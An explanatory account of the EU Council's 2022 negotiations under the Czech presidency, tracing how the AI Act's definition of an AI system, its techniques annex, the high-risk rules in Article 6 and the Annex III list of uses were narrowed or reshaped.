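# How the Czech Council presidency narrowed the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system in 2022

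## The first definition and the pressure to change it, April 2021 to June 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It puts duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use "AI systems", a category that the Act defines. Those that supply or use other software have no duties under the Act for that software, whatever the software does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021 with a wide definition. The member states' governments thought the definition too wide. In the second half of 2022, while Czechia chaired their negotiations, they rewrote it to cover fewer techniques. They adopted the result as their common position on 6 December 2022.

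### How a proposal becomes EU law

The Commission writes the first version of almost every EU law, but the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments meet, must both agree to pass it. According to the Council's guide *The ordinary legislative procedure*, they examine a proposal in up to three rounds, called readings, and the law passes once both agree on the same text. More than 85% of laws pass by the start of the second reading.

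Inside the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the text first. For the AI Act, this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. Harder political questions go up to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, and then to ministers, who can adopt a general approach, which is the Council's agreed position before it negotiates with the Parliament. Under the Council of the EU's (2019) working rules, a general approach normally serves as the opening mandate for the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. Parliament and Council must still each formally approve the result.

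The presidency of the Council passes to a different member state every six months. Its holder chairs the meetings, writes the compromise texts (redrafts on which the other governments comment) and leads for the Council in trilogues, but it cannot impose a text on the others. The Council of the EU describes the holder as an "honest broker" who rises above national interest. Häge (2019), however, argues in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that although the presidency formally only chairs, the member states have over time given it powers to shape the agenda and broker deals, which a holder could use for its own ends. Portugal, Slovenia, France and Czechia handled the AI Act in turn before the Council had a position.

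### The Commission's definition and its list of techniques

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a redraft from November 2021, shows the Commission's definition struck through. The Commission had defined an AI system as "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques" listed in Annex I of its proposal and that can, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

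The output requirement excluded very little software. A program that prints an invoice produces content, and one that rejects a wrong password makes a decision of sorts. Whether a program counted as an AI system therefore depended almost entirely on the techniques annex, which had three groups.

The annex lists machine learning approaches first, including supervised learning (fitting a model to examples with known answers), unsupervised learning (finding structure in data without such answers) and reinforcement learning (improving by trial and reward). It mentions deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, as one of many methods. All of these approaches derive a system's parameters from data instead of having a programmer set them.

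Logic- and knowledge-based approaches belong to an older tradition, in which people write down facts and rules and a program draws conclusions from them. The annex names expert systems, symbolic reasoning and the "inference and deductive engines" that draw the conclusions, along with knowledge bases, ways of representing knowledge, and inductive logic programming (deriving logical rules from examples). An expert system for benefit claims might hold the eligibility rules as a few hundred if-then statements and apply them to each applicant without learning anything.

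The last group covers statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods (looking through many possible solutions for a good one). It is the furthest of the groups from what most people would call AI. Read literally, it includes a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales and a program that plans delivery routes. The groups also overlap, since logistic regression, for instance, is a standard method in both statistics and machine learning.

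Article 4 of the proposal let the Commission amend the annex listing AI techniques by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can veto. Amendments were meant to keep the list up to date with markets and technology, and had to be based on characteristics similar to those of the techniques already listed. This was a weak limit because the list already ranged from neural networks to Bayesian estimation. In practice, the Commission could have widened the scope of the whole Act without a new law.

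### Why so much hung on the definition

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans those that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems must meet the strictest requirements, which include risk management, checks on training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. These rules apply only to AI systems, so a regulator must decide whether a piece of software is an AI system before considering its effects on people.

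An AI system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covered systems that were a safety component of a product such as a lift, toy or medical device, or were such a product themselves, if EU product law required an outside body to assess that product. The second covered systems with a use listed in Annex III, which had entries in eight areas and included hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions. Under the 2021 proposal, a system with a listed use was automatically high-risk.

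Because the definition and the list of uses were both broad, together they could cover very simple software. For example, an employer's CV filter made of ten hand-written rules was subject to the same duties as one with a neural network if it could fairly be described as an "expert system" or "deductive engine". The dispute was mainly about whether that outcome was absurd or right.

### The argument over breadth

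Supporters of the Commission's broad definition focused on the people affected by a system's decisions. If a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, the harm is the same whether the program learned its rule from data or a bank employee wrote it. A law that covered only learned rules would also give lenders a reason to prefer hand-written ones. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, protested when it learned of a Council plan to "drastically narrow" the definition. It noted that the Commission's version covered everything from neural networks to much more rudimentary systems, and feared that the Council would turn the Act into a "paper tiger".

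The other argument for breadth was that nobody in 2021 could know which techniques would matter in ten years. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal describes a "single future-proof definition of AI". But a definition that lists techniques is future-proof only if somebody keeps the list current, which made the delegated act important. In *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, Boone (2025) favours a definition that is broad enough for future technology but that only the EU's legislators can change. He would base it on what systems do, which is make predictions, recommendations and decisions. His position is coherent, though it relies on the half of the Commission's test that excluded fewer systems.

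Industry mostly objected to the list. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, called the definition "too wide" because it counted logic-based, statistical, Bayesian, search and optimisation methods as AI even where they raise no major concerns about data, opacity, safety or reliability. Seven national AI associations also complained, in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that the definition would cover almost any existing or future software. The German digital association Bitkom (2022) made a narrower request, asking for "inference and deductive engines" and "statistical approaches" to be removed from the list.

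Counting as an AI system would have brought few duties by itself. A parcel company's route planner would have met the definition but faced none of the high-risk duties, because it had no listed use and involved no regulated product. DIGITALEUROPE's point about legal uncertainty still holds, since every company would have had to work out whether its software met the definition. For banks, the definition mattered more. Credit scoring was on the list of high-risk uses, so the definition alone decided whether a scorecard built with decades-old statistical methods faced the full set of duties.

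In 2021 the Portuguese presidency noted in a progress report for the Council of the EU that some delegations thought the definition might be too broad, since it could include traditional software that the Act should not cover. Few delegations had put anything in writing by then, but they did that autumn. Ireland, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), was concerned that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes. Italy, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), wanted to narrow the definition by adding that the software must be "based on machine learning or self-running algorithms". But it also complained that the word "software" was too narrow, because a specialised chip can carry out something like biometric recognition purely in hardware.

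### The Slovenian and French redrafts

Slovenia, which held the presidency from July to December 2021, collected written comments from 18 governments and circulated the first partial compromise text on 29 November. The text defined an AI system as one that (i) receives data and inputs from machines or people, (ii) infers how to achieve human-defined objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling implemented with the techniques" in Annex I, and (iii) generates outputs that influence its environment. It also replaced "software" with "a system", which addressed Italy's point about chips.

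The middle element was the new filter. In its covering note to the Council of the EU's text, the Slovenian presidency wrote that it wanted to exclude "more traditional software systems that are normally not considered as artificial intelligence". A payroll program would be an easy case to exclude, because its programmer has already worked out how to calculate pay from hours and rates, and the program has nothing left to infer. Expert systems and trend lines are harder to exclude, since an expert system reasons and a trend line is a model, so both arguably meet the definition. Article 3 of the text defined more than forty terms, but not "learning", "reasoning" or "modelling". The techniques annex kept all three of its groups.

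Under Slovenia's Article 4, the Commission also kept its power to update the annex, but only within the scope of the definition. A new clause required it to assess every 24 months whether the list needed amending and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and spent most of its term on the parts of the Act that Slovenia had not reached, Articles 8 to 85. On 15 June it put everything in one consolidated draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The draft repeats the Slovenian definition word for word, along with Article 4 and the three groups of techniques. Because the Czech presidency worked from this draft, the phrase "learning, reasoning or modelling" is often credited to France, although Slovenia wrote it. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency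 of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*, for example, attributes the definition to the French presidency.

The redraft had not settled the dispute over the definition. The French presidency's progress report of 16 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), listed the definition first among the outstanding issues. Some member states still found it "ambiguous and too broad" and saw no clear criteria in it for telling AI from traditional software. The same passage records concerns that the high-risk rules could cover harmless systems. The presidency also noted that, even with the new reporting duty, some governments wanted tighter limits on the Commission's power to update the techniques annex.

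### The Czech options paper of 17 June 2022

Two weeks before its term began, the Czech presidency circulated a short working paper, the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The definition was again the first item. The Czechs wrote that "a large number of the Member States" still considered it too broad and ambiguous, notably because it might include simple software that nobody associates with AI.

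A month earlier the French presidency had written "some". Neither presidency named or counted the governments, so it is hard to know whether opposition had grown or the Czechs had chosen a stronger word for much the same complaints. A presidency that wants room to redraft has a reason to prefer the stronger word. Still, the complaint had stayed the same since the Portuguese report of 2021, and the Slovenian wording had plainly not resolved it.

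The paper offered four options on the definition and three on the Commission's powers, and tied the two sets together:

| Definition | Effect on the 2021 techniques | Matching options on the Commission's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Option 0: return to the Commission's 2021 text | All three groups stay | 0 or 1 |
| Option 1: keep the current text, with "learning", "reasoning" and "modelling" | All three groups stay, behind the inference filter | 0 or 1 |
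| Option 2: only machine learning techniques and knowledge-based approaches | Statistics, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation go as a separate group | 2 |
| Option 3: only machine learning techniques | Expert systems and their relatives go as well | 2 |

Option 0 kept the Commission's power to update the list by delegated act. Option 1 moved the list from the annex to Article 3, where only a new law could change it, which comes close to what Boone later recommended. Option 2 abolished the annex and explained machine learning and knowledge-based approaches in the recitals (the explanations that precede a law's articles) or in Article 3 itself. Under this option, the Commission might also receive power to adopt implementing acts, which set uniform details under the supervision of committees of member states. It could use those acts to specify and update the techniques within each category,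 but not to change the categories themselves.

Combining the two changes made narrowing attractive to governments with different worries. Those worried that the Act would cover ordinary software got a shorter list, and those that distrusted the delegated act saw it removed along with the annex. However, the narrower definition was less future-proof, and the Czech presidency also named future-proofing as a need. If an important new technique fitted neither category, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover it.

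Delegations were to state their preferences on this and the paper's other topics, including the list of high-risk uses, on 5 July. The Czech presidency planned to produce a new compromise text before the end of July and reach a general approach in December. Agence Europe reported that the presidency's draft for the working party's 20 July meeting followed Option 2.

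## The definition in the Czech drafts, July to December 2022

National experts debated the Czech options paper on 5 July 2022. The presidency then took the option with the widest support on each topic, as it wrote in the introduction to the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), though it again gave no numbers. For the definition, it chose Option 2, which limited AI systems to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. On 15 July the presidency circulated a new draft of the Act. It revised that draft three times before ministers met in December, changing a few words of Article 3(1) and more of the recitals, but it kept the structure of the July definition.

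| Draft | Dates in 2022 | Changes to the definition and its recitals |
|---|---|---|
| Second compromise text | 15 July; meeting on 20 July | New Article 3(1), with "a certain level of autonomy"; no techniques annex; recitals 6a and 6b explain the two approaches |
| Third compromise text | Meetings on 22 and 29 September | Recital 6 contrasts AI with "simpler" software instead of "more classic" software and explains autonomy; recital 6a names logistic regression |
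| Fourth compromise text | 19 October; meetings on 25 October and 8 November | "Elements" of autonomy; recital 6 mentions learning, reasoning and modelling again |
| Final text | Ambassadors on 18 November; sent to ministers on 25 November | By this stage "human-defined" has gone from Article 3(1), and recital 6 measures autonomy by the absence of "human involvement" |

The numbering of the Czech drafts starts at "second" because the Slovenian and French drafts together count as the first. Governments had until 2 September to comment in writing on the July text. After the September meetings, the presidency asked governments only for the points they felt most strongly about. The ambassadors in Coreper then agreed unanimously to pass the final text to ministers without changes.

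### The wording of Article 3(1)

The July draft made autonomy a condition, which neither the Commission nor Slovenia had done. In its comments to the Council of the EU, Germany objected that providers need to know whether the law applies to them, and that the required level of autonomy would stay unclear at least until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on it. Germany proposed "elements of" autonomy instead, arguing that a system either has such elements or does not. The presidency adopted that wording in the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), "for reasons of clarity and precision".

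Changing "a certain level" of autonomy to "elements" of autonomy made the test easier to apply, but also easier to meet. The old wording implied a minimum, whereas any trace of autonomy would count as an element. Recital 6 in the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the final Czech text, describes autonomy as the degree to which a system functions without human involvement. A payroll program that runs unattended overnight meets that description, so the definition could exclude it only through another clause.

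In its comments to the Council of the EU, Bulgaria welcomed the new definition and its alignment with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It also liked a stricter amendment proposed in the European Parliament, under which an autonomous system works from set objectives "without being limited to such instructions". The payroll program would fail that test, and so, arguably, would some expert systems. The presidency did not use the amendment. The final Act refers instead to "varying levels of autonomy", according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Recital 6 had contained that phrase throughout the Czech drafts.

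Next, an AI system works from "machine and/or human-provided data and inputs". This excludes almost nothing, since few useful programs take no input.

The requirement that the system "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" has more effect. The presidency kept "infers" from the Slovenian draft, and the word still excludes the payroll program. But Article 3 does not define "infer", so whether the definition covers the hardest cases depends on the recitals.

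In July the objectives still had to be "human-defined". By November that adjective had gone from the article. The likely reason is in the October note on recital 6, where the presidency explained that people give a system its final objectives but the system may set intermediate ones by itself. For example, a warehouse robot told to fetch a parcel might first clear a blocked aisle without being told to. Under the July wording, its maker might have argued that the robot was pursuing an objective no person had defined, and so fell outside the law.

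The inference must use "machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches". This requirement is what narrowed the definition. The presidency said it wanted criteria clear enough to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems". The "and/or" also covers systems that combine the two approaches, such as a program that reads invoices with a neural network, then checks them against hand-written tax rules.

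Finally, the system must produce outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. The text adds "generative AI systems" in brackets after "content". In its comments to the Council of the EU, Poland called the word "generative" in recital 6 "critically misleading" and asked the presidency to cut it, but the word stayed in both the recital and the article. Poland had more success with its complaint that the recital lacked "modelling" as a key element of AI. The October draft gave learning, reasoning and modelling capabilities as examples of what sets AI apart. However, these capabilities were now only examples in a recital, whereas they had been part of the definition in the Slovenian text.

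### Old techniques in new recitals

The Czech drafts removed one of the three groups in the techniques annex, which covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation, but recital 6a restored most of it. The recital lists "statistical techniques for learning and inference" among the methods of machine learning, with Bayesian estimation as an example, and also lists search and optimisation methods. In September the presidency added logistic regression, which the 2021 annex had not named.

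Recital 6b, on logic- and knowledge-based approaches, repeats the annex's second group almost item by item, from knowledge representation to expert systems. It also adds search and optimisation, so these appear under both headings.

The old techniques came back with conditions. A statistical method counted as a way of doing machine learning, and recital 6a defined learning as "optimizing from data the parameters of the model". A report that lists average loan losses by region does not optimize a model's parameters, so it was no longer covered, though in 2021 it could have counted as a "statistical approach" that generates content.

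The two examples that made the 2021 annex look absurd are harder to dismiss:

- **The sales trend line.** A spreadsheet that fits a line to last year's sales chooses a slope and an intercept from data. That is learning in the recital's sense. Recital 6a adds that machine learning typically handles problems on which other approaches fail, but "typically" does not make this a requirement.
- **The route planner.** It may learn nothing, but a road map is a set of entities and relationships, and recital 6b describes an engine that extracts new information by "sorting, searching, matching or chaining". A planner searches a map for the shortest route. Read that generously, the recital might cover many database queries as well.

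A court could still exclude both. The annex was a binding part of the 2021 definition, and using a listed technique met the technical half of the test. In the Czech text, the list is in recitals, which only guide interpretation, and a system must also infer and have some autonomy. The Czech text therefore narrowed the definition less by deleting the group than by adding these conditions, whose limits nobody had settled.

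Some governments wanted to narrow the definition further. One delegation, in comments published as the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), proposed excluding "traditional statistical and inferential approaches" and keeping only algorithms that act with actual autonomy or derive their outputs in an opaque way. The presidency moved in the opposite direction by naming logistic regression. Germany wanted to end the list in recital 6b after "inference and deductive engines", partly to avoid misunderstandings about processes that other laws already regulate. This would have dropped expert systems by name but changed little in substance, because an expert system consists of a knowledge base and an inference engine, and both would have stayed on the list.

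### Rules that people write

Recital 6 explicitly excludes one kind of system, those that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Yet recital 6b includes expert systems, whose knowledge it describes as "usually encoded by human experts". Both sentences were in the July draft and remained in November.

Credit scoring is a good test of the definition because it was on the list of high-risk uses. A lender might have three programs for deciding on loans.

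The first is a hand-written scorecard. Credit officers give an applicant 20 points for a permanent job and 15 for owning a home, and take away 30 for a missed payment. Anyone with 20 points or more gets the loan. The officers chose every number from experience.

The second scorecard uses the same questions, but logistic regression sets the weights. The model estimates the probability of repayment as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃. Each x is an answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and each b is a weight. Software searches for the weights that make the actual repayments and defaults on past loans most probable, and the lender rounds these weights into points. From then on, this scorecard adds up points in the same way as the first.

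The third program has a rule base and an inference engine. One rule might classify the income of a self-employed applicant with less than two years of accounts as unverified, and another might require a guarantor for any applicant with unverified income who wants more than €10,000. The engine takes the facts about an applicant, finds the rules that match, adds their conclusions to the facts and repeats until nothing new follows. It can therefore combine the two rules to link self-employment to the need for a guarantor, even though no single rule does so.

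| Program | 2021 proposal | December 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written scorecard | Doubtful: covered only if a table of points counts as an expert system or statistical approach | Not covered: people alone defined its rules |
| Scorecard with fitted weights | Covered: a statistical approach | Covered: recital 6a names logistic regression |
| Rule base with inference engine | Covered: an expert system | Probably covered: recital 6b against the exclusion in recital 6 |

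The third row is the hard case. The exclusion in recital 6 is better read as covering programs that carry out fixed steps, but not an engine that combines rules to reach new conclusions, because such an engine "infers". Taken literally, the exclusion would remove every rule base written by people, which is nearly all of them. The words "logic- and knowledge based approaches" in Article 3(1) would then cover almost nothing, and courts avoid readings that make a law's words meaningless.

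If the rule base is small, a programmer can work out every chain in advance and write the outcomes as one flat list of if-then statements. The new program makes the same decision about each applicant as the original, but under this reading there is a good argument that the law doesn't cover it.

In its October comments to the Council of the EU, Ireland identified a related gap between the first two rows, using decision trees as an example. A decision-tree algorithm learns from past cases which yes-or-no questions best separate, say, good borrowers from bad ones. People can then write the result down as ordinary rules. Ireland explained that companies often use such trees to draft "business rules", which an expert reviews and adjusts before use. In principle, the word "solely" might prevent those rules from qualifying for the exclusion, but Ireland warned that companies could get round it.

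The worry is justified, because nothing in the finished rules shows where they came from. The Act's technical documentation would show their origin, but only providers of high-risk AI systems have to write it. A lender that regards its rules as hand-written would therefore not produce the document that could prove otherwise. The presidency did not change the sentence.

### Article 4 and the power to update

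Removing the annex also removed the Commission's power to amend it by delegated act. Under the new Article 4, the Commission could adopt implementing acts to "specify the technical elements" of the two approaches, but could not add a third. The acts had to take account of market and technological developments, which Recital 6c also gives as reasons for them.

The change also took away Parliament's veto over updates. An implementing act under Article 4 goes through the "examination procedure", in which a committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's draft and can block it by qualified majority. When the presidency proposed the same procedure for general-purpose AI, it openly said the appeal was that the member states would "keep the final say".

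It is less clear how much the Commission could do with the new power. The presidency wrote in its covering note that the acts could "specify and update techniques", but the article contains only "specify". The difference may be small in practice, because Recital 6a defines learning so broadly that almost any future method that fits a model to data would qualify without an update. This breadth also weakens the objection that Option 2 would quickly go out of date.

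The text lacks two safeguards. Article 4 gives operators no period to adapt if the definition is later broadened, although the delegation that wanted to exclude traditional statistics had asked for a reasonable one. The September draft also deleted Article 84(1a), which appears to have contained the two-yearly review added by Slovenia, because it referred to the removed annex.

### Too narrow or still too wide

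The hand-written scorecard supports part of Access Now's fear of a "paper tiger". A lender could use it to refuse someone the same loan that a scorecard fitted to data would lead it to refuse, and would have no duties under the Act. The bans also cover only AI systems. The Czech text extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, but a landlords' association that marked tenants down using a hand-written table of points would fall outside it.

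Under the narrower text, an applicant rejected by the hand-written scorecard would keep other legal protections, as defenders of that text can point out. Recital 5a leaves EU law on data protection, consumer protection, employment and fundamental rights untouched, so an unlawful refusal is still unlawful no matter who wrote the rule. But under the same recital, the Act is meant to make those rights more effective through transparency, technical documentation and record-keeping. The applicant would not get these new records, which could help to prove a breach.

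A better argument for treating the two scorecards differently is that somebody chose each weight on the hand-written one and can be asked why. Fitted weights can reproduce past discrimination without anyone deciding that they should, for instance if a postcode stands in for ethnic origin.

Those who found the text too wide could also reply that a fitted scorecard with ten weights is easy to read, and an auditor can easily see the weight on postcode. This supports the opacity test that one delegation had proposed. The test would separate readable models from unreadable ones, which fits the worry about hidden discrimination better than asking who wrote the rule. But opacity comes in degrees, so somebody would have to decide how much is enough, which is the same problem Germany had raised about autonomy.

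Bitkom had wanted two items deleted from the 2021 list. Recital 6b of the Czech text still includes "inference and deductive engines", and recital 6a includes "statistical approaches" in a more limited form. Judged by that request, the Czech text gave industry less than the word "narrowed" suggests.

The United States was not satisfied either. In October 2022 it sent the Commission and some EU capitals an informal position paper pushing for a narrower definition, according to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*. The U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) praises the EU's "thoughtful architecture" but raises concerns about whether the Act would support or restrict transatlantic cooperation. Euractiv noted that the paper followed much of the feedback Washington had sent in March, so some of its complaints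 may predate the Czech drafts. But the paper addressed the September revision, which no longer included the techniques annex.

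## The high-risk rules and the Council's agreement, July to December 2022

Governments also disputed the high-risk rules. The 2021 proposal classified every AI system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Czech options paper (Council of the EU, *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate*, 2022) records that some governments feared the broadly worded entries would capture systems unlikely to violate fundamental rights or cause other significant harm. There were also calls to keep only uses that were clearly defined and backed by an impact assessment.

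The paper offered governments two remedies, which they could combine. They could edit the list by deleting entries, adding new ones or making existing ones more precise. They could also add "another horizontal layer", a general condition that a system with a listed use would have to meet before the high-risk duties applied.

The Czechs outlined two versions of this layer. In the first, the law would set broad criteria for significant risk, and each provider would assess its own system against them. In the second, classification would depend on the system's output. A system that made fully automated decisions would always be high-risk, while one that gave information to a human decision-maker would be high-risk only if that information was significant for the decision. The Czechs expected the second version to be easier for providers, and suggested starting from existing guidance on medical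 software.

### From human validation to "purely accessory"

The July draft followed the second version closely. A listed use was high-risk if its output was "immediately effective", with no need for a human to validate it, or if its output was information that was the sole basis for a person's decision, or at least "not purely accessory" to it, and could therefore lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Estonia reproduced this wording that October in the Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*.

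Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one job and buys a tool that ranks them. The hiring entry in Annex III covers systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates, so under the 2021 proposal the tool is high-risk however the company uses it. Under the July draft, the result depends on what happens to the ranking:

- The tool sends a rejection to everyone below 50th place. Its output takes effect without validation, so it is high-risk.
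- A recruiter makes the decision but reads only the top 20 applications. The ranking has settled the fate of the other 380 applicants, which is hardly accessory, so the tool is still high-risk.
- The recruiter reads and scores all 400 applications, and looks at the ranking only afterwards, in case she has missed someone. The provider could now argue that the output is purely accessory. If that is right, the provider no longer has to check the training data, write technical documentation or design the tool for human oversight.

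The software may be identical in all three cases.

In September the presidency dropped the first condition, on validation. That left a single test, under which a listed use was high-risk if its output was not purely accessory and could therefore lead to a significant risk. By November the presidency had turned the sentence round. Article 6(3) of the Council of the EU's final text made a listed use high-risk *unless* its output was purely accessory and "not therefore likely" to lead to such a risk. In September a system needed two features to be high-risk, whereas in November it needed two features to escape:

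| Output of a system with a listed use | September wording | November wording |
|---|---|---|
| Not accessory, significant risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Not accessory, no significant risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Purely accessory, significant risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Purely accessory, no significant risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

Cases in the two middle rows may be rare. The word "therefore" suggests that the drafters thought the risk followed from the weight of the output, in which case only the first and last rows would ever arise. Recital 32 still frames the test as the September draft did, so a provider whose system falls in a middle row could cite the recital against the article, though the article should prevail because it is the binding text.

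Recital 32 also makes the third ranking case harder for the provider to win by stating that information which amounts to profiling should not "typically" count as accessory. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work, and a ranking of job applicants fits that definition well. The word "typically" leaves the provider only a little room to argue otherwise.

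The recital's examples of outputs that may be purely accessory are document management and translation "for informative purposes". A program that files applications by date clearly fits. Translation is less obviously harmless, because a recruiter who reads no Polish will judge a Polish applicant on the translated CV, and a mistranslated qualification could lose that applicant the job. Such a translation system might belong in the table's third row.

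### Estonia's objections

Estonia supported clarifying the scope of Annex III but had two serious concerns about this approach. The first was about tools that advise a human decision-maker. Estonia argued that a lot of evidence showed these tools were among the most problematic for fundamental rights so far, and that the law must not exclude them. It therefore welcomed the removal of the July condition on human validation, which had treated a person's sign-off as a reason to be less concerned.

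Estonia also worried that nobody could apply the words "purely accessory" with confidence. The provider has to classify its system before selling it, but the customer determines how much weight the output carries. The maker of the ranking tool cannot know whether recruiters will read 400 applications or 20. Estonia foresaw that a provider could get round the rule by writing contracts that allow only accessory use, then ignoring what customers actually do. It had learned from four years of applying the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that unclear scope weakens both compliance and enforcement.

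The whole Act relies on the provider's statement of what a system is for, so a provider could misdescribe any listed use. A false claim that a hiring tool is not for hiring is easy to expose, but a claim that recruiters largely ignore the tool is much harder to check, because the evidence is in the habits of each customer's staff. Article 6 did not require providers that exempted themselves to tell a regulator, and they would have had no duty to register the system or document it as high-risk.

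Estonia wanted the law to list the exempt uses explicitly, perhaps in a separate annex that the Commission could update, an idea close to the exceptions in the final Act. If the Council kept the accessory test anyway, Estonia asked for wording that made it a limited exception, and proposed an "unless" clause. The Council kept the test, but Estonia seems to have shaped the text. The November version has an "unless" clause and requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts within a year of the Act's entry into force, specifying the circumstances in which an output would be purely accessory. The phrase about those circumstances also matches Estonia's draft almost word for word.

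### Changes to the list of uses

The final Czech text deleted three uses from Annex III of the 2021 proposal, all concerning the police or border authorities, and added two.

The first was police detection of deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video). The deletion may have changed little, because the list still included police systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. That category arguably covers detectors that investigators use to check whether a video is genuine.

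The second was crime analytics, which means searching large data sets for hidden patterns and connections. Here too, neighbouring entries still covered systems that profile people during an investigation or use profiling to predict offences. A system that links burglaries by method and location, without profiling anyone, would no longer be high-risk.

The third deleted use was checking whether travel documents are authentic. No other entry clearly covered it, so this deletion probably had the most effect. A program that wrongly flags a genuine passport as forged can leave a traveller stuck at the border.

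The Czech text kept other entries but narrowed them. The 2021 proposal covered any AI system that allocated tasks to workers, while the Czech text covered only allocation based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A delivery app that gives the best shifts to the fastest riders would therefore be high-risk, but one that gives each order to the nearest rider would not be high-risk on that ground.

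**Critical infrastructure.** The July draft also removed uses in environmental protection and pollution control, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk*, which relied on reporting by Euractiv. France wanted the presidency to cut the critical infrastructure entries further. However, the final text added digital infrastructure to the entry for roads, water, gas, heating and electricity. The addition was small, since the entry covers only safety components. Recital 34 gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

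The Slovenian text of November 2021 had already made insurance a high-risk use (Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues, *Proposed EU AI Act*, 2022). A later draft dropped the entry, and the Council of the EU's October draft "reinserted" some insurance uses. PYMNTS described the choice of uses as a heated topic among the governments. A final change in November limited the entry to risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and left the rest to existing insurance law.

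Recital 37 justifies the addition by the danger of financial exclusion and discrimination. The trade association Insurance Europe's *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022), issued on the day ministers adopted the text, objected that insurance was the only sector the Council had added without an impact assessment, apart from the narrow case of digital infrastructure. It said an assessment should have examined whether existing supervision already dealt with the risks. The complaint about procedure is strong, given the calls in June for a list based on impact assessments, but it does not show that insurance is safe. The price of a life policy can decide whether someone gets cover at all, much as a credit score can decide whether they get a loan.

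The text exempted micro and small enterprises from the insurance and credit scoring entries if they built the system for their own use. EU rules count a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A small lender that fitted its own scorecard to past loans would therefore be using an AI system, but not a high-risk one. Recital 37 justifies the credit scoring exemption on the grounds that such firms have little impact and customers have alternatives. This reasoning is less convincing for an applicant whom every larger lender has already refused.

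**Biometric categorisation** systems use faces, voices or other bodily data to sort people into groups, for example by apparent age or ethnic origin. Biometric Update listed them among the July deletions, and the biometrics section of the final text has only one entry, for remote biometric identification. The presidency did not count categorisation among its three deletions from the 2021 list, probably because the Commission had put the word in the section's heading but had listed only identification systems beneath it. Biometric Update reported Euractiv's suggestion that the Council could later offer Parliament exempted uses such as this one in exchange for something else.

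The identification entry was also unsettled. In its September comments to the Council of the EU, Germany reserved its position on biometric identification because its internal discussions were continuing. In October the presidency restored the word "remote", which it had earlier removed, to make clear that the rules did not cover systems such as fingerprint identification.

### The power to delete uses

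The 2021 proposal let the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act, but not remove any. Some governments disliked this one-way power. The options paper suggested either abolishing the power, so that only a new law could change the list, or extending it to deletions. The presidency chose to extend it to deletions.

Under the new Article 7(3), the Commission could remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer posed any significant risk to fundamental rights, health or safety, and if removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The second condition is hard to meet because removing a use also removes the duties attached to it, so the Commission would probably have to show that another EU law protected people equally well. If the EU later adopted detailed rules on insurance pricing, for example, insurers could ask the Commission to remove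 their entry.

Estonia objected to including the size and likelihood of AI's benefits among the criteria for judging risk under Article 7. It argued that a risk to fundamental rights needs a remedy however useful the system is, and that nobody may trade those rights for a benefit. The criterion stayed, and the conditions for deleting systems from the high-risk list refer back to it, so the Commission could weigh a system's usefulness when deciding whether its risks were still significant.

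Parliament could therefore veto a later deletion from the list of high-risk uses, but not the implementing acts that would define "purely accessory". A broad definition might exempt many more systems from the high-risk rules than deleting one use would.

### National security, police and borders

According to the options paper, by June 2022 a "vast majority" in the Council supported excluding national security from the Act, and only the wording was unsettled. The French text excluded systems developed or used "exclusively" for military or national security purposes. The final text dropped "exclusively" and excluded AI systems "if and insofar" as any public body or private company supplies or uses them for military, defence or national security activities.

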